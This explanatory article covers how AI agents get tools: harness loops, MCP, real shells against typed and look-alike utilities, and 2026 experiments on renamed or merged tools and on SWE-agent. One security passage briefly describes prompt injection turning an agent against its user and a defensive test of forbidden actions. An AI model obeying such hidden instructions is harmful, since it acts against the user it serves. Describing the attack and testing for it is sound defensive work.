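# Tools for AI agents: external programs or built-in utilities that imitate them

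## In what ways can an agent be given a command such as "search these files"?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, editing text, fetching web pages and running programs. The model itself only produces text, so if a user asks an agent to search a folder, a program outside the model has to open the files, and the findings have to reach the model as text. The software that arranges this, called the harness, offers the model a set of tools, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, pairs a harness with Claude models.

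Developers disagree about what kind of tools to give a model. Some provide a command line that can run any program installed on the machine. Others write a separate function for each operation, or supply commands that look like familiar programs but are implemented in the harness. The choice affects how well the model performs, how much it costs to run, whether its commands work as intended, and how much damage a bad command can do.

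### The loop behind every tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model determines when to request one, and the model never runs anything itself. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments.
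3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness sends a new request that contains the earlier messages, the model's call and the result.
5. The model either emits another call, which leads back to step 3, or writes its final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same cycle for OpenAI's models, where one reply may contain several calls. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the developer usually just reads the outcome, but the model still requests the operation and receives a result.

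All of this uses tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that a model processes and vendors charge for. A model's context, the text it has before it when it writes a reply, has a maximum length. According to Anthropic, tools add tokens through their descriptions, calls and results. OpenAI also bills tool definitions as input, and suggests as a soft rule offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

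Because step 4 resends the conversation, the model processes a search result again with each later request. If a search returns 2,000 tokens and ten requests follow, the model processes 20,000 tokens of input for that one result. Vendors may discount input that repeats an earlier request, but the repeated text still takes up space in the context.

The description in step 1 usually includes a schema, a machine-readable statement of the form that data must take. Here is one for a simple search function, written in JSON, a common text format for names and values:

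```json
{
  "name": "search_files",
  "description": "Find lines that contain a word.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "word":   {"type": "string"},
      "folder": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["word", "folder"]
  }
}
```

The schema specifies, for both the model and the harness, that a valid call contains two pieces of text. Before any search begins, a harness can reject a call that leaves one out.

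Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The standard lets one program, the server, offer tools of this kind to any harness that follows the protocol. According to MCP's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and schema. When the model makes a call, the harness forwards it as `tools/call`. The server answers a request for an unknown tool with a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix, but it answers a call containing a wrongly formatted date with an ordinary result that includes an error flag and an explanation, so the model can correct the date and try again.

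The version of 28 July 2026 also removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back later. MCP governs only how tools and results are communicated, so a server can use it to offer a weather lookup or an entire command line.

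### What a shell does

A program on a disk runs only when the operating system starts it. The running copy, called a process, has its own memory and, unless restricted, can read and change whatever the user who started it can.

A shell, such as the widely used bash, is a program that reads text commands and starts other programs to carry them out. When bash reads the line `grep timeout notes.txt`, it starts the search program `grep` as a new process and passes it the word `timeout` and the file name. `grep` writes each line containing `timeout` to its standard output, the channel for a program's results. A terminal window displays this output on the screen, while an agent's harness captures it and passes it to the model.

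A process returns an exit code when it ends, a whole number that by convention is 0 for success. Other values vary by program, and a harness has to interpret them. For `grep`, 1 means only that no line matched. Anthropic documents that Claude Code accepts exit code 1 as a valid result from `grep`, `find`, `diff` and a few other commands, and treats it as a failure from everything else, including `pgrep`, which searches running processes and also returns 1 when nothing matches.

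A shell is useful largely because it can join programs. A pipe, written `|`, feeds the standard output of one process into the next, so `grep timeout notes.txt | sort` sorts the lines containing "timeout". A redirection, written `>`, sends output to a file instead, and a loop repeats a command for each item in a list. A line or two of shell text can therefore do a job that has no dedicated program.

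### One search, four designs

Suppose a folder named `project` has three subfolders. In `api`, the word "timeout" appears three times in `client.py` and twice in `server.py`. In `docs`, it appears once in `setup.md`, and in `tests`, it appears four times in `test_client.py`. It appears in no other file, and never more than once on a line. The agent has to find every file that contains "timeout" and count the matches in each folder.

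With a real shell, the harness offers one tool whose main argument is a string of shell text. The model might fill it with this:

```bash
grep -rl timeout project
grep -ro timeout project | sed 's|/[^/]*$||' | sort | uniq -c
```

The first line searches the folder and everything below it (`-r`) and lists the matching files (`-l`). In the second, `-o` prints every match on a line of its own with the file's path in front. `sed` then deletes everything from the last slash onward, which leaves the folder, `sort` brings identical lines together, and `uniq -c` merges and counts them. Bash starts five processes to do this, each running an external program, but the model has emitted a single call. The harness returns:

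```text
project/api/client.py
project/api/server.py
project/docs/setup.md
project/tests/test_client.py
      5 project/api
      1 project/docs
      4 project/tests
```

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes bash as a routing layer. The heavy work may happen in Python, Git (a version-control program), a database or a compiler. The harness adds controls around the shell, such as cutting off long output and reporting the exit status. In Claude Code, each command runs in a separate process with a default time limit of two minutes. A change of folder can carry over to the next command, but environment variables (named settings that a shell passes to programs) do not.

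A typed tool is a function that a developer defined in advance, with a name, a description and arguments of declared types. Claude Code has one named Grep, with three output modes: the names of matching files, the matching lines, or a count for each file. A call to a tool of this kind could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Grep",
  "arguments": {
    "pattern": "timeout",
    "path": "project",
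    "output_mode": "count"
  }
}
```

The harness runs the search code behind the function and returns the counts:

```text
project/api/client.py: 3
project/api/server.py: 2
project/docs/setup.md: 1
project/tests/test_client.py: 4
Total: 10
```

This also takes one call, but the tool can't group counts by folder, so the model has to add 3 and 2 itself as it writes the answer. This is easy with four files, but with four hundred the model could easily make mistakes, and all four hundred counts would enter the context. Developers could add a function that counts by folder, and OpenAI advises merging functions that a model always calls in sequence, but they would have to foresee the need.

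In exchange, the harness can identify the type of action from the tool's name before performing it. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Grep can search the working folder without the user's approval in Claude Code's manual mode, whereas Bash requires approval for anything outside a set of read-only commands.

Look-alike utilities let the model write the same two lines of shell text as before, but the harness runs them with its own command interpreter and its own versions of `grep`, `sed` and the rest, without starting any external program. These versions often work on a virtual filesystem, meaning files and folders that software presents to the agent, wherever the data is actually stored. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes a shell of this type with `grep`, `sed`, `find` and dozens of other commands. A developer can present the folder `/my/project` to the agent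 as `/workspace` and hide everything else on the machine. The toolkit's sample command, `grep -rn TODO /workspace`, looks like ordinary bash.

*just-bash*, a similar shell from Vercel Labs, returns standard output and an exit code for each command. It keeps files between calls but resets the working folder and environment variables. The search again takes one call in an imitation shell and returns the same text as the real programs, provided the shell supports every option in those two lines. If its `uniq` had no `-c`, the model would get an error or a wrong answer and need at least one more call to work around it.

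In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program whose only permitted actions are calls to a fixed set of typed tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, built a version in which the program is Python, the tools appear as ordinary Python functions, and the environment that runs the program provides no shell or other means of acting. Suppose the search tool is available there as a function `grep` that returns each matching file's path with its count. The model could write:

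```python
hits = grep(pattern="timeout", path="project", output_mode="count")
folders = {}
for path, n in hits.items():
    folder = path.rsplit("/", 1)[0]
    folders[folder] = folders.get(folder, 0) + n
print(list(hits))
print(folders)
```

The model emits one call, the program itself. The harness runs it, and the program in turn makes one call to the typed search tool and does the addition. Only the printed text returns to the model:

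```text
['project/api/client.py', 'project/api/server.py',
 'project/docs/setup.md', 'project/tests/test_client.py']
{'project/api': 5, 'project/docs': 1, 'project/tests': 4}
```

The per-file counts stay inside the program. If the user had asked for just the totals per folder, the model could have left out the first `print`, and a search through thousands of files would have added only a few lines to the context.

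All four designs can count one word in a single call. For separate counts of five words, a real shell, an imitation shell that supports loops, and the Python program still need only one call, because they can loop over the words. The typed Grep tool needs five calls. The model may make all five in one reply, which saves waiting, but five full sets of per-file counts still enter the context.

### Two meanings of "built-in"

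Product documentation applies the word "built-in" to two of these designs. Anthropic uses it for the typed tools that ship with Claude Code, such as Grep, Read and Edit. Zed, a code editor, has a similar set of built-in tools for its agent, one of them named `grep`. But *vbash*, another imitation shell, comes with more than 115 "built-in commands", and those are look-alike utilities, among them `sed`, `awk`, `sort` and again `grep`. The word "builtins" has the same sense in *go-bash* (2026). (There is an older usage as well: in ordinary bash, a builtin is a command such as `cd` that the shell performs itself without starting a program.)

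A reader can learn little about a tool's design from the name `grep`. Zed's `grep` is a typed tool that receives named arguments, while the one in *vbash* receives a line of shell text and has to parse it as bash would.

Real products also mix the designs. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out its typed Grep tool by default, and the model searches by writing `find` and `grep` commands for the Bash tool. The shell is real, but the harness makes those two names run embedded versions of two other search programs, bfs and ugrep.

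### Usability, predictability and security

Usability here means that the model uses a tool correctly and with few tokens. One measure of both is tokens per solved task, which is the total number of tokens used in all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. An agent that uses 400,000 tokens on ten tasks and solves eight of them scores 50,000. A tool whose calls use few tokens but often don't help solve the task will do badly on this measure.

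A tool is predictable if a model can tell from its name, description and syntax what it will do. A tester can measure this by running a fixed set of commands with known correct outcomes and recording the share for which both the output and the exit code match. For a look-alike `grep`, the tester can get the correct outcomes by running the real `grep`. A typed tool has no original, so the tester has to derive them from its description. The match should be exact, because the next command in a pipe may depend on a single colon or space. According to the beta notice of *go-bash*, the byte-level output of some of its commands may still change.

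An agent may issue a harmful command by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to turn it against its user. To test a tool's security, a tester can list forbidden actions, such as reading a password file outside the project, deleting a file the user never shared and contacting an unapproved web address, then attempt each one through the tool and count the successes. A real shell may allow all three unless it runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Strands Agents says its shell gives the agent access only to what the developer has granted. That claim comes from the product's maker, and this test is one way to check it.

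Improving a design on one measure can make it worse on another. For example, an imitation of the download program `curl` that refuses every address outside an approved list will do better than the original on the security test, but worse on the predictability test when a command names a blocked address.

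## Why does it matter whether a tool resembles what the model saw in training?

In the shell version of the "timeout" search, the tool's description did not need to mention `grep` or explain options such as `-r` and `-l`, because the model already knew the command from training. The model can apply the same knowledge to a look-alike `grep`. A developer who invents a search function instead has to describe it in the prompt and hope that the model follows the description.

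This is a reasonable argument for familiar commands, but a model can learn to use a tool in more than one way. Several 2026 experiments changed the names and shapes of tools to find out what a model's skill with them depends on.

### Three sources of skill

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Public text includes many shell commands in manuals, scripts and forum answers, so the model learns that `grep` is usually followed by certain options, then a pattern, then a path. It learns Python and JSON in the same way, so a typed call isn't unfamiliar either.

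During post-training, the model practises tasks, often with particular tools. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. If every successful attempt included a call to a tool named `Go`, training reinforces both the decision to walk somewhere and the habit of writing `Go`.

The remaining source is the description of each tool in the prompt, which a developer can change without training a model.

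Suppose a developer renames `grep` to `find_lines` and updates the description to match. If the model's skill comes from the prompt, it should perform as well as before. If the skill comes from pretraining, the model should do somewhat worse, because it has never seen `find_lines -rl` and has to work out the options from the description. If the skill comes from post-training, a model that practised only with `grep` should do worse, but one that practised with hundreds of differently named tools may do just as well as before.

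Suppose the developer merges `grep`, `find` and `cat` into one tool called `files`, with an argument that selects the action. A model that relies on the prompt should do worse only to the extent that the new form is harder to write. A model that relies on pretraining loses the familiar syntax. A model with narrow practice could lose the most, since it may go on calling tools that no longer exist. It could even do worse than it did before it practised, which would be hard to explain except by the narrow practice.

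### Thirteen household tools, renamed and merged

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, ran an experiment that can detect this. They used ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table. They turned the game's commands into 13 typed tools and trained two small models from the Qwen family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the original tool names. They then tested the models on 274 other tasks with three versions of the tools. A call to walk to a drawer looked like this in each:

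```text
original:      Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
renamed:       NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
consolidated:  ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The consolidated version merges the 13 tools into 5. The prompt always described the current version, and the harness rejected calls in any other form. The following success rates, in percent, are for a harness that gave each tool a one-line description. GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while GiGPO also compares individual steps that start from the same situation.

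| Model | Training | Original | Renamed | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 56.0 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GiGPO | 65.6 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |

After GRPO training, the 7B model scored almost as well when the tools were renamed, but on the consolidated tools its score fell to 2.7%, well below the 13.5% it scored without any training. The untrained model did better with the consolidated tools than with the original ones, so the new form can't be much harder in itself, and the training caused the drop.

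Renaming alone did not harm some of the trained models, but it severely hurt one. The 3B model trained with GRPO fell from 56.0% to 19.7%, while the 3B model trained with GiGPO lost only about two points. The effect of renaming therefore depends on the training method as well as the names used in training.

When the 7B model trained with GiGPO was given the consolidated tools, 81.2% of its calls had an invalid form. It called tools that existed in neither training nor the test, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`. These names look like a blend of the `Go` it practised in training and the naming habits of ordinary code, though the experiment can't separate the two influences.

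Better information in the prompt helped. Kim and colleagues built a richer harness that explained when each tool works, listed the valid tools after every step and reported what the agent was carrying. When the 7B model trained with GiGPO had this harness in both training and testing, it fell only from 86.9% to 69.6% on the consolidated tools, and 95.7% of its calls had the right form. (The list of valid tools comes from the game's simulator. Many real harnesses have no equivalent.)

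But the extra information did little for some models that had not trained with it. Using the original tools, the 7B model trained with GRPO under the sparse harness scored 55.6%. With the rich harness only at test time, it scored 55.4%, while a model that had trained with the rich harness scored 77.9%. With GiGPO, the corresponding gap was only 4.7 points. A developer who writes longer descriptions for a model trained on short ones may therefore get less improvement than expected.

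These small models were trained in a single game with a single set of tools. In a similar test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score of a model trained with GiGPO under a sparse harness also fell, from 54.7% to 33.5%. A large commercial model trained with many sets of tools may well adapt better, but this study doesn't test that.

### Which changes hurt models that never practised with the tools?

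Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, covered far more models and changes. They created 12 artificial domains with 168 operations and 2,748 tasks, and wrote software that rewrites a set of tools into an equivalent set. The software translates the model's calls back into the same underlying operations, so the tasks stay the same. They tested nine open-weight models on all 32 versions of the tools, and two closed models on 13.

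Merging all the functions in a domain into a single tool, with an argument to select the operation, lowered the median model's success rate by 19 percentage points. Splitting the tools had little effect, even in a version with over ten times as many functions as the original. With the merged tool, the newest open models, from the Qwen3.5 family, lost less than 7 points when the arguments formed a flat list, but their success rate fell to between 20% and 25% when the arguments sat inside another object.

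Changes to the wording mattered much less. Removing the descriptions, reordering the arguments or adding a group name in front of each tool name left most models close to their original scores. Replacing the names with meaningless identifiers hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model. So either a good name or a good description can be enough. Each test changed only one thing, though, and models would presumably do worse with a tool that had neither. The closed models were a partial exception, because adding group names was one of the changes they handled poorly.

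The largest drops in performance came from versions of the tools that split one action into several calls. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 77% of the tasks with the original tools. It solved 28% when it had to open a transaction, write the arguments one by one and then commit, and 7% when it had to look up each tool's arguments before using it.

To see how many failures were only errors of form, Liu and colleagues reran the tests and accepted calls that broke the rules of the current version but clearly identified an operation. This made the most difference with the fully merged tools. The Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models had chosen the right operation but kept calling it by its original function name instead of using the merged tool. The domains were artificial, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on these particular functions. It seems more likely that the errors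 came from a general tendency to give each operation its own function. The Qwen3.5 models made almost no errors of this sort.

Training on the original tools didn't eliminate the habit. Reinforcement learning on those tools alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on the fully merged version from 36% to 47%, while training on a mixture of seven versions that included the merged one brought it to 79%. The benefit extended to new combinations of the changes in the mixture, but not to new kinds of change.

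Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain the calling convention raised Qwen3-4B's success by 28 points on the merged tools and by 45 points on the version that required a lookup, but it barely helped on the other versions.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, and the same changes lowered scores there. Merging tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by between 26 and 67 points on three of the four, while changes to a single tool's wording or layout kept it within 10 points of the original. Developers can test how a particular model handles such changes without running every task. About a hundred tasks per version ranked the versions in nearly the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order). Short practice instructions that the researchers generated from the tool descriptions predicted the results much less well, because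 models often followed a convention in isolated calls and then broke it during a longer task.

Tools also change gradually after release, as developers rename a field or forget to update an example. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, simulated such changes for Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
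|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |

The "before" scores all come from the same unchanged tools, yet they differ by a point between runs, so the losses in the first two rows are about as large as the noise. Adding an extra tool lowered the score more, but each of these dialogues originally came with just one tool, so the model now had to make a choice it hadn't faced before. The result is still a reason for caution about offering a typed `Grep` alongside a shell with `grep`, because even a model that knows both tools well has to choose between them.

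Many of these failures were easy to repair. On 200 tasks from a different benchmark, where the changes were harsher, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had a program check each call against the schema and return the specific errors to the model. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, a second attempt without this feedback reached only 61.0%. The same method added just three points for Llama-4-Scout, which often left out the tool's name altogether.

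### The same action as a command and as a structured call

All the tools so far took structured calls. A shell command differs from a typed call in its form as well as in its familiarity, and Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested the form separately. They gave models the same actions either as tools in the style of MCP or as text commands:

```text
MCP:      {"name": "scienceworld__go_to",
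           "arguments": {"destination": "greenhouse"}}
command:  bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'
```

Software translated both into the same internal action, which the same code then checked and carried out. The models also received the same task information and step limits. The `bench` commands belong to the experiment and are not Unix utilities, so no model could have remembered them from old scripts. At most, a model could recognise the general pattern of a command with flags and quoted values.

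The experiment tested six models on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop, and 100 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. ALFWorld counts completed tasks, while the other two give partial credit on a scale up to 100.

| Model | ALFWorld, command | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, command | WebShop, MCP | ScienceWorld, command | ScienceWorld, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
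| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 on ALFWorld with commands and 20.1 with MCP, the one large gap in the table. On WebShop the same model did slightly better with MCP. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 pairs and MCP in eight. Without the ALFWorld result for Qwen3-14B, the other 17 pairs average about half a point in favour of MCP. There is no sign here that one form is generally better, though a particular model may do badly with one of them in a particular setting.

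Malformed calls alone can't explain the collapse of Qwen3-14B, because 22.6% of its attempts on ALFWorld failed under both forms. The form also affected which actions the models chose. On WebShop, Qwen3-14B's valid actions shifted by 6 percentage points from searching to clicking when it used MCP. Of all 2,004 pairs of runs, 94.3% diverged, usually early and mostly because the model had chosen a different action. After that, each run had its own history, and a small initial difference could grow.

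The form also affected how many tokens the model used. With MCP, Qwen3-14B used about 55,000 more tokens per task on ALFWorld, where it took more steps, and 35,000 fewer on WebShop, where it took fewer steps and used less text in each.

Shi and colleagues also took 338 moments from the runs and tried every combination of three parts of the interface: how the prompt presents the actions, how the model must write its answer, and how the harness words its feedback. The form of the answer often mattered most. In the ALFWorld moments, Qwen3-32B's calls were invalid at most 1% of the time when it had to use the MCP form, and 87% to 89% of the time when it had to write a command. Those moments can't be typical, because only 5.7% of the same model's attempts with commands failed in complete ALFWorld runs. The test shows that the form can matter a great deal at a given moment, but its percentages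 don't indicate how often calls fail in ordinary use.

Some of the errors with commands are familiar to anyone who has used a shell. In one WebShop task, a model searched for "men's dress shirts" and put the phrase in single quotes. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early, and the harness rejected the command because the last quotation mark was unmatched. The same phrase worked in the MCP version because JSON encloses text in double quotes. Models can make errors with JSON too. On ALFWorld, a model left out the required `arguments` field and wrote the tool's arguments directly beside its name.

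For such cases Shi and colleagues propose a repair method called DART, which separates the choice of an action from the way the model writes it:

1. After a failed call that has changed nothing in the environment, the harness asks the model to choose an action in a neutral JSON format.
2. The harness checks that the action is currently possible, and from then on holds it fixed.
3. The model writes exactly this action as a command or an MCP call.
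4. If the result is wrong, the model gets one chance to correct the form without changing the action.

In a task about pillows, for example, the model had to select the size `18''x18''`, in which each pair of apostrophes stands for inches. The shell's quoting rules removed the apostrophes, so the command contained `18x18`, a size the shop did not list. DART kept the intended value fixed until the model found a way to quote it that preserved the apostrophes.

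Shi and colleagues tested DART only with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model's score rose in all three environments, by 0.8 to 6.7 points with commands and by 4.4 to 9.0 points with MCP. It also used 4,300 to 27,100 fewer tokens per task with MCP, while the change in token use with commands ranged from 800 fewer to 4,800 more. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from fixing the form, because DART also has the model choose an action again after the failure, and the model may simply choose better. The ordinary harness also allowed one retry, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, but the extra step of choosing might.

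### Does the model already know `grep`?

A model can use a tool it saw in training without instructions in the prompt. If it writes a correct line with `grep -ro`, `sed` and `uniq -c`, and nothing in the prompt explains those options, its knowledge must come from training. This saves tokens, because the harness doesn't have to send a manual with each request. None of these four studies tests the stronger claim that this knowledge lets an agent do its work better than it would with a well-described typed tool.

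Kim and colleagues come closest to isolating familiarity, because they compare the same model before and after practice on the same tools. But that familiarity comes from post-training, and the tools are for household chores. Liu and colleagues found that names alone seldom matter much when the descriptions are good, which counts somewhat against the claim. However, their functions had no well-known originals, so they couldn't measure how much worse a model performs when a well-known name is removed. Shi and colleagues deliberately used commands that no model could have memorized.

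Other evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Claude Code searches through the shell by default on macOS and Linux, which would make sense if models are especially good with familiar commands, but also if the main benefit is that a shell can combine commands. Comparisons of shells and typed tools on complete tasks have the same problem, since they usually change both familiarity and the ability to combine commands. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Jonggeun Lee and others, who observed that small models invent tool names that follow the conventions of their pretraining data. Lee's group responded by renaming the tools to suit the models. This is more direct evidence that pretraining shapes tool calls, but it concerns naming conventions, not knowledge of a specific program.

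To test directly whether familiarity matters, a tester could give a model the real `grep` under its own name and under a made-up one such as `zorb`, with the same full manual in the prompt. Any difference in success would be due to the name. A third version could keep the name `grep` but swap the meanings of two options, with a manual that correctly describes the swap. If the model relies on memory, it should make more mistakes with this version than with `zorb`. To find out whether the memory comes from old scripts or from practice during post-training, the tester would also need a copy of the model from before that stage, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

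A company that makes both the model and the harness, as Anthropic does, can let its model practise with the exact tools that the harness will offer. A developer who gives the same model a differently shaped tool for the same job may lose part of that benefit, even if the new tool looks more like the classic Unix programs in old scripts. The ALFWorld results suggest that the loss can be severe when training was narrow. A vendor can reduce the loss by varying the tools during training, at least for the kinds of variation that the training includes.

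There is also an objection to the value of old scripts themselves, which is that many of them are bad. Take this common way of searching every file in a folder:

```bash
for f in $(ls); do grep timeout $f; done
```

A bash loop that runs `grep` on each file can fail when a file name contains a space. For example, bash can split `meeting notes.txt` at the space, so that `grep` looks for two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt`, that don't exist. Writing `grep timeout *` avoids the problem. A model that has seen both versions thousands of times has learned both, and the frequency of a pattern in public text is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Post-training can correct such habits if the practice tasks include awkward file names and penalise the resulting failures. If all the practice files have simple names, the unsafe loop succeeds and the training reinforces it.

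Familiarity also makes any difference between a tool and its original more likely to cause errors. A model given `grep` may use options it learned in training, including ones that an imitation doesn't support, whereas it would have to rely on the description of an unfamiliar tool such as `find_lines`.

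## Do agents do better with a shell or with purpose-built tools?

In an influential 2024 experiment, agents did better with purpose-built tools, but in most comparisons from late 2025 and 2026 they did better with a shell. Better models partly explain the reversal. However, the shell in the newer comparisons can often do things the competing tools can't, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a shell is the better way to perform a given action.

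### SWE-agent's special commands

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models need their own kind of computer interface, just as programmers benefit from code editors with search panels and error highlighting. They built an agent, also called SWE-agent, that repairs software. It could run ordinary Linux commands, and they added special commands for the steps it took most often:

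- `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` looked for file names or text and returned at most 50 matches. If there were more, the model received no matches at all, only a suggestion to write a narrower query.
- `open` displayed a file 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, and `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` and `goto` moved this window.
- `edit` replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. A linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it, checked each edit. If the edit introduced a serious error, the harness discarded it, explained the error and asked the model to try again.

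The harness also shortened the history it sent to the model, reducing every result older than the last five to a single line.

Yang and colleagues tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects. An agent solves a task if the project's tests pass after its changes. On a subset of 300 tasks called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 with SWE-agent (18.0%) and 33 with a plain shell (11.0%). Both prompts included a demonstration of how to solve a task. Without the demonstration, the rates were 16.3% and 7.3%. The paper's introduction reports a 10.7-point advantage for SWE-agent, which matches only the comparison between SWE-agent with a demonstration and the shell without one.

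Removing or changing one part at a time gave a better idea of what helped:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| `edit` without the error check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that displays one match at a time | 12.0% |
| `open` displays the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |

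Without `edit`, the agent did no better than it did with the plain shell. GPT-4 Turbo then had to rewrite a whole file to change a few lines, or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method shows the changed text afterwards, so the model could easily miss a mistake. The smaller differences in the table amount to fewer than ten tasks and may be due to chance.

A purpose-built tool could also make the model perform worse. With the search that showed one match at a time, the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context, and it solved fewer tasks than with no special search.

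The SWE-agent experiment shows only that well-designed additions to a shell helped GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. It no longer settles the question, mainly because the special commands made up for that model's weaknesses. It also never tested whether typed tools can replace a shell, because SWE-agent included one.

### Coding with bash alone

SWE-agent's developers later built mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't have the special commands. Its description on PyPI, the Python package index, says that bash is its only tool and that models are now capable enough not to need much of the earlier machinery. The model can write its command as plain text, so the agent also works with models that don't support structured tool calls. CERN's *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a copy of the description for that release, gives a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by hand. This score isn't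 comparable with SWE-agent's 18.0%, because both the tasks and the models differ.

The agent repeats the loop of call and result until the model submits its changes. In another group's version, EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic*, the model submits by printing a fixed phrase followed by the changes. By default, that version offers bash as a typed tool and falls back to plain text.

SWE-bench has a leaderboard called Bash Only, which runs every model in the same minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent. The maintainers avoid tuning the agent for higher scores because they want to compare models, not agents. A high score on this leaderboard shows that a shell is enough for many coding tasks, but not that the same model would do worse with typed tools, since the leaderboard has no runs with them.

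Schmid made that comparison on a set of coding tasks, using one harness centred on bash and another with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. He reports that the bash harness performed "on par or better", but gives neither scores nor the number of tasks, so his result is closer to an experienced developer's observation than to a measurement. It still carries some weight because a few months earlier he had recommended separate tools and warned against editing files through the shell.

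One of his examples shows what has changed since 2024. To rename a variable in four files, the model wrote a short Python script inside a single bash command. The script first counted how often each piece of text to be replaced occurred, and would have stopped without changing anything if a count was wrong. It then updated all four files, and the same command ran a formatter, a type checker and the relevant tests. SWE-agent's developers had to build a check of this kind into `edit`, but here the model wrote one itself for a single use.

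### Five interfaces for office work

Mak and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, carried out a larger comparison outside pure coding. Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, an agent product that can use a shell-based harness, so it isn't a disinterested party. They gave Anthropic's Opus-4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same tasks with five interfaces:

- typed tools only
- typed tools and bash
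- bash only
- bash with a permanent folder, where the prompt encouraged the model to save scripts for later tasks
- programmatic tool calling with the same typed tools

The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company. Agents work with code, shared files, a project tracker and a chat service, and GPT-5 plays the coworkers. One task is to compare résumés in the file store with hiring requirements the agent has to find in the chat. The benchmark came without typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 for its 174 tasks. The second, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. It came with 20 typed tools.

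The scores below give partial credit, on a scale up to 100. Tokens are in thousands per task, and costs are estimates per task.

| Interface | Model | TheAgentCompany: score | Tokens | Cost | APEX-Agents: score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | Opus-4.8 | 44.9 | 945 | $1.20 | 41.1 | 397 | $0.73 |
| Typed tools | GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 465 | $0.66 | 39.8 | 328 | $0.52 |
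| Typed tools and bash | Opus-4.8 | 67.2 | 569 | $0.55 | 47.2 | 396 | $0.60 |
| Typed tools and bash | GPT-5.5 | 66.3 | 508 | $0.60 | 45.5 | 257 | $0.42 |
| Bash | Opus-4.8 | 69.4 | 264 | $0.37 | 48.5 | 215 | $0.48 |
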